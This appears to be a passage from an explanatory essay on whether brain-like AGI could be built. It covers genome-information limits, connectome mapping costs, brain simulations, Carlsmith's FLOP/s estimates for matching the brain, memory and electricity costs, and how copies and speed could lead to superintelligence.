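Byrnes gives three reasons why an engineer could copy the brain's principles without a full explanation of the brain.

A learning algorithm can be far simpler than what it learns, as in his example of the image-recognition network. If most of the knowledge in the cortex is also learned, then much of the complexity in an adult's brain comes from that person's experience. An engineer who had the learning rule could let the machine acquire its complexity through learning.

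This would also change the lesson of the microprocessor study. The chip's activity reflected both its design and the game it was running, and the methods could not separate the two. Activity in an adult brain similarly reflects both how the brain learns and what it has learned. Byrnes wants to understand only how it learns, which corresponds to the chip's design and is the smaller part. But Jonas and Kording were also looking for the chip's design, and their methods did not find it.

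An algorithm is also simpler than the physical device that runs it. One of the basic circuits in a processor outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. That is all the circuit contributes to the computation, but a physical description of it would cover several transistors, their voltages and the layout of the silicon. Similarly, much of the chemistry in a neuron might keep the cell alive or carry out a simple operation with unreliable parts. But nobody can be sure which chemistry can be left out until they know the algorithm, and in the worm, the drifting chemicals turned out to carry some of the signals.

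Finally, Byrnes thinks engineers can leave out much of the brain. Besides the learning algorithm, a machine would need some of the innate machinery that directs learning. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post he revised in 2026, he suggests that this might be little more than a drive towards curiosity, a tendency to pay attention to people and their speech, and some signals that help set up the learning network. He points out that software can already tell whether a sound is human speech. Engineers could leave out hunger and the fear of spiders. But he says he doesn't really know what belongs on the list. Even if the list is short, it may be hard to discover.

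### What fits in a genome

The human genome gives a more general reason to expect simple principles. It has about 3 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four, so it carries 2 bits of information:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes.

Zador compares this with the size of a complete wiring list. He takes the brain to have 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so the whole list would need

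10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes.

The list is roughly 600,000 times too big for the genome. (Zador estimates a million times or more, slightly above what these figures give.) The genome can therefore hold only rules for growing a brain, and the rest has to come from development and experience. The inherited instructions that allow a newborn to become a physicist fit into less than a gigabyte, along with the instructions for the rest of the body.

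The futurist Ray Kurzweil took this reasoning further in 2010. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, that about half of these concern the brain, and that the brain's design therefore amounts to roughly a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers replied, in *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* (2010), that the genome specifies proteins and is not a program for the brain. He argued that a brain grows out of the interactions between those proteins and between cells, which nobody can work out from the DNA alone. Kurzweil answered that he was only estimating how much information the design contains, not proposing to read it from the genome.

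Kurzweil's answer is fair, but he concedes a lot in it. The laws of chemistry are the same in a brain and a mushroom, so Myers's point adds little to the amount of information that is special to brains. But it does mean that the rules are in a form people can't read. A short answer may also be very hard to find. A modern encryption key fits into 32 bytes, for example, and nobody can find one by searching. The genome argument limits how complicated the brain's principles can be, but not how long it will take to find them.

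### How much of the work evolution has already done

Although Zador did the arithmetic, he argues that evolution has packed a great deal of useful structure into the small genome, so the brain is not a simple learning algorithm that starts with nothing. He thinks this structure explains why animals can do so much so soon after birth. Colts walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them.

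Zador describes evolution as a slow kind of learning that has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals. Each generation passes on what worked, but only in a form compressed enough to fit in the genome, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck. A later paper, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), models this process as two nested learning loops, with the inner loop representing an animal's lifetime and the outer loop representing evolution. Its results suggest that the bottleneck favours simple circuit patterns that animals can reuse and adapt. If Zador is right, engineers who found the cortex's learning rule would still need the starting structure, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce.

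Byrnes can accept most of these examples, because he thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus hold many innate behaviours. The evidence from the cortex, where he expects learning from scratch, is mixed. Most people have a patch of cortex that specializes in faces, and those who lose it have lasting trouble recognizing faces. That looks like innate structure, although a person still has to learn which face belongs to whom. Rat pups form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, although each map is new. A learning algorithm with some built-in architecture would also produce these results.

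Engineers may not need everything that evolution supplied. Zador explains the value of innate behaviour with two imaginary species that are equally capable as adults. One reaches 98 per cent of its adult performance at birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. The first species outcompetes the second because fewer of its young die and it can breed sooner. A program in a data centre has no predators, so its owners can let it perform poorly while it learns. They can also give it far more data than any child receives.

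Zador argues that "general" intelligence is really a narrow set of human abilities, and that only a machine with a brain-like structure could match them. He compares other machines to an aeroplane, which outflies a bird in many ways but cannot dive for a fish. In 2019 he wrote that artificial networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language. Language models have since become fluent with a design that resembles the brain only loosely, so his claim now looks too strong, at least for language. It may hold up better for his other examples, such as stalking prey or building a nest.

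### Whether the cortex runs one algorithm

The search would be shorter if every part of the cortex worked the same way. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that all of it does, and that the visual, auditory and other areas differ mainly in what they connect to. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The auditory cortex developed cells that responded to the orientation of lines, like those in the visual cortex, and the ferrets responded to lights as things they saw rather than heard. Their vision was less sharp than normal visual cortex provides, so the two areas are not completely interchangeable.

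Zador also reports that the auditory cortex is wired much like the visual cortex, and he takes seriously the long-standing idea that the cortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit with minor variations. He adds that the cortex's basic organization is about 100 million years old, and that there is no evidence that humans use any neurobiological principle that mice lack. If humans use no such principle, researchers can look for the brain's principles in mice, where they can do experiments they could not do on people.

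The microprocessor is a reason for caution about inferring a single algorithm from similar parts. Its transistors are all of one type, but some form registers, some do arithmetic and some decode instructions. The case for a uniform cortex is stronger, because it is based on similarities between whole circuits and not just individual cells. But areas of the cortex also differ in their mix of cell types and the thickness of their layers, and nobody knows whether these differences are minor settings of one algorithm or signs of several.

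Even a single algorithm might need many different training signals. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, which praises Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems, describes its author's 2016 proposal that evolution built many specific cost functions (measures of error that learning tries to reduce). Different cost functions may train different parts of the cortex. This proposal fits well with Byrnes's account. If it is right, researchers could find the one algorithm and still have to discover a long list of signals that make it learn the right things.

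### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

Researchers have made much faster progress in mapping brains than in explaining how they work. To make a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. The table shows the state of mapping in late 2025, based mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues.

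| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for several individuals | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | A few tiny areas, in patients |

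The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it, but people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, they had fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money and that recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that paying people to check the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. The work would take up to 17 years.

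The Asimov Press essay estimates that mapping the connections in a mouse brain would now cost about $100 million and take five years, because of three recent advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, so that cheaper light microscopes can show the connections. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, has developed protein labels that make neighbouring neurons glow in different colours. Google's PATHFINDER software can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

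This estimate is optimistic. It comes to about $1.40 per neuron, roughly a seventieth of what the recent zebrafish work cost per neuron. Checking a mouse brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres, would take more than 7 million hours at PATHFINDER's speed. The budget can cover that only if most of the hours are cheap computer time, or if the coloured labels make most of the checking unnecessary. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, the map would cost far less than Wellcome expected.

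Mapping a human brain would be much harder, since the images alone would take up at least 2 zettabytes, about two thousand times as much as those of a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental physical barrier to mapping large brains, because dead tissue can sit under a microscope for as long as necessary. But recording activity requires a living animal, and they expect recording single neurons across a whole mammalian brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn how wiring determines activity in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply what they learn to larger brains, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

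### What the simulations leave out

Large simulations can make the science look further along than it is. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran 120 times slower than a real brain. But the researchers did not know how the neurons should connect. According to Asimov Press, they estimated the wiring from one researcher's MRI brain scan, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

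In 2025 the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, and its Japanese partners simulated the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Their model had almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and its neurons were more detailed than those in the Fudan model. But its synapses did not change with experience, so it could not learn, which is the ability that matters most to someone looking for the principles of intelligence. Both projects show that computers can handle networks of this size, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone knows what to put in the networks.

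The fruit fly has given better results, because modellers can use a map of its actual wiring. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model of all 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain. When they sent a simulated sugar signal into its taste neurons, activity spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding. The pattern broadly matched recordings from real flies, and the model also correctly predicted parts of the circuit for grooming. This is evidence that researchers can learn what a circuit does from its wiring, even with very simple model neurons. But feeding and grooming are largely innate, so these results are little help in understanding how a brain learns new things.

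Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue in a review that measurement limits copies of human brains more than computing power does. The Brighter Side of News summarizes the review in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. The researchers want to judge a model by how much biological data constrains it rather than by how many neurons it has. By that standard, the Fudan simulation is a much poorer copy of a brain than the Berkeley fly. The researchers expect models of living people to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistical estimates for larger areas and MRI scans of the whole brain.

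### Why a map is not yet a principle

If all the gaps were filled, a laboratory would have a perfect map of a mouse brain and a simulation that behaved exactly like the mouse. Jonas and Kording started with the equivalent for a computer chip. They had a perfect map and simulation of it and could change anything they liked, but their methods still did not explain how the chip worked. They do say that the map was the crucial first step, because without it they would have had no simulation to study.

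A model that matches the data may also still be wrong about how the brain works, because different mechanisms can produce the same activity. In one recent project, researchers built models of the brains of 6,986 people from MRI scans, dividing each brain into 90 regions and adjusting the model until its simulated scan resembled the real one. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* points out that such a model can reproduce a signal without identifying the process that caused it.

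The same problem affects "digital twins", AI models that learn to predict how real neurons will respond. A group led by Andreas Tolias of Stanford University trained one on recordings from mice watching films, and in 2025 reported that it could also predict responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data. Researchers can run thousands of experiments on it in a day and then check the most interesting ones in live mice. But the twin is a large neural network that people do not fully understand, so although it is more convenient to study than a mouse's brain, they still have to work out the principle.

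A principle would have to be much shorter than the data it explains and work in new situations. Researchers can test a proposed learning rule for a brain-like AGI by writing it as a program, starting it with random settings, giving it a body or a stream of data, and seeing whether it learns what an animal learns. Passing the test would not prove that the brain uses the same rule, but an engineer who only wanted an intelligent machine would not need that proof.

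Maps and simulations can still help people find such a rule. If an emulated mouse could learn, researchers could remove one biological detail at a time and see which removals stopped it from learning. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a version of this for worms, flies and fish, in which researchers collect as much detail as possible about one animal and then find out by experiment which details an emulation needs. Researchers would still have to explain what the necessary details do, but they would have fewer to explain.

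### Who is looking, and when they expect to find it

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even if related fields are included. A community this small can grow quickly if funders become interested, so past progress may be a poor guide to future progress.

Some organizations are trying to extract the brain's principles instead. Hawkins's theory is the basis of the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit that grew out of his company Numenta. It publishes software made of many similar modules, loosely modelled on cortical columns. The modules learn about objects by moving sensors over them and then vote on what they have found. Byrnes credits Hawkins with accepting that this work may lead to AGI, though neither claims to know how long that would take. The Astera Institute, a Californian non-profit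 where Byrnes is a research fellow, also supports work on how brains compute.

Google DeepMind borrows from neuroscience more selectively, and its scientists have also used ideas from AI to study the brain. AI researchers had already developed a method that predicts a range of possible rewards and not just the average. In 2020, DeepMind scientists and colleagues at Harvard reported that dopamine neurons in mice seem to do the same. If AI methods often help neuroscientists in this way, the brain's principles may turn up in machine learning before anyone recognizes them in the cortex.

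Asimov Press expects the first brain emulations of simple animals, such as fruit flies or fish larvae, within years. It considers it plausible that its readers will live to see a human one, probably "in the next few decades". The essay bases these forecasts on the falling cost of mapping and on other trends. Costs are fairly easy to project, but there is no method yet for working out a brain's activity from its wiring, and cost projections can't be used to predict when someone will find one.

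Byrnes estimates that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but adds that it might take less than 5 or more than 25. He thinks a competent researcher might need only a few attempts to work out the innate machinery, though it might also prove very hard. Once someone has a complete algorithm, he expects the remaining engineering and training to take only a couple of years. Most of the uncertainty is therefore about the cortex's learning algorithm, and no trend line shows how close researchers are to discovering it.

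Such forecasts have a bad record. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that his field could build a human brain in ten years. He later helped found the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded for a decade and which ended in 2023 without building one. These failures are a reason to distrust confident forecasts of quick success, but they don't show that the answer is far away. If Byrnes is right about the engineering, people could spend decades with little visible progress and then have only a couple of years between finding the algorithm and running it at a superhuman level.

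## How much computing power it would take

Even after the brain's algorithm was found, running it would take a sufficiently powerful computer at a price someone would pay. Premise 3 is that such hardware exists or soon will. Published estimates of the required speed range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, mostly because some are for matching what a brain can do and others are for copying the brain itself.

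Researchers usually measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it does each second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Carlsmith looked for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying the only bridge already across the river. Counting its bricks shows how many would be enough, but a cleverer design might need fewer.

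### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts events at synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he estimates that a spike, or electrical pulse, reaches each one between once every ten seconds and once a second. In the simplest model, an arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. He allows up to 100 FLOP in case real synapses do something more complicated. The ends of his range are therefore

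10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Several earlier estimates were higher because they assumed 10 to 100 spikes a second per neuron. The brain does not have enough energy for that many. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of even 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The program also has to work out when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The higher figure is enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic model of the currents through a neuron's membrane, but he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that more detail than necessary. Learning might roughly double the total if the brain's method takes about as much computation as backpropagation. Glia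 and drifting chemicals could strongly affect behaviour and still add little computation, because they mostly act slowly or on many cells at once.

The range could be too low if single neurons do more than these models allow. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer artificial neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. If every neuron needed such a network, simulating the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But a program may not have to imitate each neuron that closely to match the brain's abilities.

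### Other ways to estimate it

Another method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, and scales up. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith applies it to the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion, which he estimated needs 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does more than that, and networks that predict its output more accurately use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. The retina-based estimates therefore span eight powers of ten, too wide a range to do much to confirm or refute the synapse-based estimate.

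Physics provides a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

If one FLOP can do the work of at least one erasure, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be enough. The brain probably works far below this limit. Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that a nerve fibre spends energy carrying a signal from one place to another without computing anything.

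Finally, the research group AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain moves signals and assumed that it has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a few existing computers. The result was 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this estimate, and there is no strong reason to expect a brain to have the same ratio as a supercomputer.

Joseph Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10 per cent. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low figures. In 2020 a graphics chip costing about $10,000 could already do 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷.

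### Why an emulation costs more

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, estimated the cost of copying the brain itself in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Their figures, as Carlsmith reports them, depend on how finely the program models the brain:

| What the program models | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| The chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ |
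| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

The computing power needed is the number of things the program tracks, times the number of updates per second, times the FLOP per update. Finer detail can raise all three. Carlsmith's synapse-based estimate assumes that the program can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10¹⁵ synapses and 10 FLOP per update, this comes to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which matches Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for a human-scale simulation. A program that tracks molecules has to update vastly more things, far more often.

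In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most attendees placed the necessary detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. Simulating the chemistry would take ten million times as much computing power as simulating the spiking neurons, or about 25 million Fugaku supercomputers. Builders of an emulation have to include every detail they cannot rule out, so they need more computing power when they don't know which details matter. Builders of a brain-like AGI would not need this extra computing power, but they would first have to work out the brain's algorithm.

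### A lifetime of experience

The figures so far are for running a machine that already knows things. The builders of a brain-like AGI would also have to pay for its education. A person of about 32 has lived for 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's central figure, that much experience takes

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its language model Grok 4, the largest figure Epoch had published as of September 2025. If Carlsmith is roughly right, that is about 500 times the computation a human brain does while growing up.

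This does not mean they could train a brain-like AGI today. A child starts with the structure evolution supplied, which the calculation leaves out, and existing programs usually need much more practice than people do. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played about 5 million games of Go in training. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to match that. Researchers would probably also need computing power for many failed attempts before one worked.

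They would also want to shorten the education. A computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take the full 32 years. Finishing in a month would require about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of the supercomputer Fugaku, and the experience would have to arrive nearly 400 times faster than it does in life. That is possible with recordings and virtual worlds, but not with a robot learning in a real kitchen.

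### Memory may run out first

A fast processor is no use if it has to wait for data. Carlsmith cites estimates that a synapse's strength takes somewhere between a fraction of a bit and about 5 bits to record, so one byte, which is 8 bits, should be enough:

10¹⁴ synapses × 1 byte = 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the synapses would take 1,250 of them. Newer chips hold several times as much, so a few hundred would be enough. An emulation also has to record which neurons each synapse connects, which adds about 460 terabytes by Zador's figures. Zanichelli and colleagues put the total for a human-scale simulation at 1 to 3 petabytes (1,000 to 3,000 terabytes) and name memory and the connections between chips as the main bottlenecks.

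Storing the synapses of Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes of memory. He did not have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which required more computation but less memory.

### The claim that one gaming processor is enough

Byrnes thinks people could eventually run a human-level AGI on much less. In 2023 he gave a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card would be enough to run one at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He allows about three years after the first such machine for people to make the program more efficient. Forecasters on the website Metaculus, considering a lower standard of intelligence, gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, several thousand times what the card can do.

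He starts from Carlsmith's synapse count but takes the low end of most of its ranges, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the card's 8.3 × 10¹³. He then argues that the real requirement is perhaps a hundred times lower, because programmers who understood the algorithm would not have to simulate neurons. He gives the example of a programmer who needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate a Super Nintendo console faithfully, although rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs.

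More surprisingly, he argues that the cortex stores little information for its size. He guesses that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would compress to about 100 gigabytes and that it holds a hundred times as much vocabulary and general knowledge as any person. A person's vocabulary and general knowledge would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He thinks this kind of knowledge fills at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would store about 10 gigabytes, or less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. The brain might need so many synapses because they also do calculations.

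In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized about 9,000 books. That much data no longer fits in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his odds the same, partly because he thinks a mind uses only a small part of what it knows at any moment. The rest could presumably be stored in slower memory.

Critics dispute both halves of the estimate. The researcher David Dalrymple argues for 1,000 FLOP/s per synapse, which would raise the total to 10¹⁷. One commenter on the post notes that graphics cards reach their advertised speed only when multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons have no connection, so a card would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the hardware needs of AI, thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics processors because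 of memory. As Byrnes understands him, squeezing knowledge into less space means using it takes more computation. Byrnes replies that GPT-3 already seems to do about ten times as much thinking per FLOP as the language areas of the brain. But the two kinds of "thinking" may not be equivalent, and another commenter objects that Byrnes assumes a language model already stores everything human language ability requires.

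In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that one gaming processor could also train such a system from scratch. This depends heavily on his hundredfold saving. If the algorithm needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the processor would take about 24 years to process 20 years of experience, but at 10¹² it would take about three months. Training may also need more memory than running does. Byrnes now thinks that a brain keeps track of a huge number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case later evidence supports one. A system could discard most of these after training, but it can't tell which ones to discard while it is still learning.

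The claim about running a system could be true, but it depends on several optimistic guesses, and the claim about training it is even weaker. Nobody can test either claim without the algorithm.

### Electricity

A brain's 20 watts would barely light a room, while one H100 draws up to 700 watts. Some people conclude that digital machines could never match the brain affordably. Byrnes answers with a short calculation. If a machine used a thousand times as much power as a brain, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost

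20 watts × 1,000 = 20 kilowatts, or $2 an hour.

That is less than the minimum wage in the United States. Even the 1,250 H100s needed to hold every synapse would use only about $90 of electricity an hour, before cooling. The chips would cost much more. In 2023 Byrnes noted that anyone could rent eight Nvidia chips of an earlier model for under $10 an hour, and at that rate 1,250 would cost about $1,500 an hour. Few employers would pay this for an ordinary worker, but a company might pay it for an exceptional scientist who could work around the clock. Inefficiency therefore limits how many of these machines people would run and what they would use them for, but it does not prevent anyone from building one.

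### If the estimates are wrong by a factor of 1,000

If the central figure is a thousand times too low, the machine would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Data-centre chips from 2022 can do up to about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so it would take at least 1,000 of them, about as many as would be needed to store the synapses anyway. A lifetime of learning would take 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Epoch's estimate for training Grok 4. A large company could afford both. If the central figure is instead a thousand times too high, a gaming card would be many times faster than necessary, but it could run the program only if it had enough memory.

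If the machine needed 1,000 times less memory than estimated, it would need 100 gigabytes, which is Byrnes's revised limit. If it needed 1,000 times more, it would need 100 petabytes. That would fill the memory of more than a million H100s, and only the richest companies and governments could run even one machine.

Premise 3 therefore holds even if the estimate is off by this much in either direction, at least for a brain-like AGI that learns about as efficiently as a person. Simulating every molecule would remain infeasible in either case, since even 10⁴⁰ FLOP/s is far beyond any computer. But an error this large would greatly change how many machines the world could run and how many people could own one, which matters for regulation. The possibilities range from a few institutions each running a single machine to anyone with a good gaming PC running one.

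## Whether the machine would be smarter than humans

Anyone who had the brain's algorithm and the hardware to run it could build a machine about as intelligent as a human. According to premise 4, people or the machine itself could then improve it beyond that level. Even without improvements, a human-level program would get more done than one person, because its owner could run many copies. It is harder to tell whether a machine could think better than any person, and how long it would take to get from human level to superintelligence.

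### Three forms of superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organization in many general areas. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and can do things that people in practice cannot, just as people can do things that chimpanzees cannot. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, any of the three could eventually lead to the others.

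Bostrom points out that electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and signal to one another about two million times faster. A chip needs many operations to do the work of one neuron, so a machine would not think ten million times faster than a human. But its owners could speed it up by buying better chips or improving the code, which nobody can do for a human brain.

Exact copying makes a collective superintelligence possible. A surgeon takes more than a decade to train, and training a second takes just as long. Copying a trained program takes only as long as copying a large file, and the copy has all the skills and memories of the original.

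Copies can also merge what they learn. If a thousand identical copies of a neural network study different material, a computer can average the changes to their connections and apply the result to all of them. A person who has learned Portuguese can help others learn it only slowly, through speech and practice. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, regards this sharing as one of the main advantages of digital minds over human ones. But sharing has limits. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, note that a record of someone else's actions may not be enough to teach a learner how to act.

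Two other advantages might lead to a quality superintelligence. A computer can hold a larger network than fits in a skull, and programmers can edit the machine's motivation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes suggests giving a machine more intellectual curiosity and more interest in getting things done, and less interest in status and gossip. Nobody knows how much more capable the cortex's algorithm would become in a larger network, or how much of a scientist's success comes from curiosity.

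Some digital advantages may also have drawbacks. Genewein and colleagues describe an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who points out that people take in and express information very slowly compared with how much their brains process. He thinks this forces them to form deep, compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that exchanges data quickly might need such models less and never form them.

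### A year's work by 1,000 copies

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 copies of a machine that matches a good researcher, each at ten times human speed. In one year they do

1,000 copies × 10 years of thinking each = 10,000 person-years of work.

Extra copies of the machine would be as useful as extra speed if the work consisted of thousands of unrelated problems. But most projects have steps that depend on earlier ones, and extra copies help less with those than extra speed does. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who runs at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side may be only slightly faster than one.

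Experiments impose a stricter limit. Suppose that a fifth of a project's time goes on waiting for cells to grow or metal to wear out, and that the rest is thinking, which the machines do s times faster. The project then takes this fraction of its original time:

0.2 + 0.8 ÷ s

If s is 10, the fraction is 0.28, so the project finishes about 3.6 times faster. If s is 1,000, it finishes just under five times faster, and no value of s raises the speedup above five. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses the same reasoning against rapid self-improvement, noting that if a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can get at most ten times faster.

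Better planning could shorten the waiting time, however. If it made half of the experiments unnecessary, the limit on the speed-up would rise from fivefold to tenfold. A rich laboratory could also run many experiments at once. Even a fivefold speed-up would fit fifty years of medical research into ten. The limit also differs greatly between fields, since drug companies wait years for clinical trials while pure mathematicians have almost nothing to wait for.

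Whether the 1,000 copies would count as a superintelligence depends on the definition. The definition used so far requires a superintelligence to far outperform the best individual humans. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their superintelligence has to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. Ten thousand such experts would do 100,000 person-years of work. To do as much in one year, the laboratory would need 10,000 copies instead of 1,000, and enough hardware to run them. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast human-level machines would fall short of superintelligence, even if no single machine were smarter than a person.

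### Why human level may not be a ceiling

People differ greatly in what they can work out, although their brains have nearly the same design. John von Neumann contributed to quantum mechanics, game theory and the design of computers, and most people could not have done any of this however hard they tried. It would be a strange coincidence if the cleverest person so far had reached the limit of what the design allows.

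Human brains also have to meet requirements unrelated to thinking. A baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, and an adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Some anthropologists think the energy a mother can supply limits a baby's brain growth before birth more than her pelvis does, but neither limit applies to a data centre.

Chalmers builds his argument for premise 4 on extendible methods, the kind that are easy to improve:

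- If there is AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
- If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend that method.
- Extending it will yield a system more intelligent than any human.

A learning algorithm fits the first step better than brain emulation does, since its owners can simply enlarge the network.

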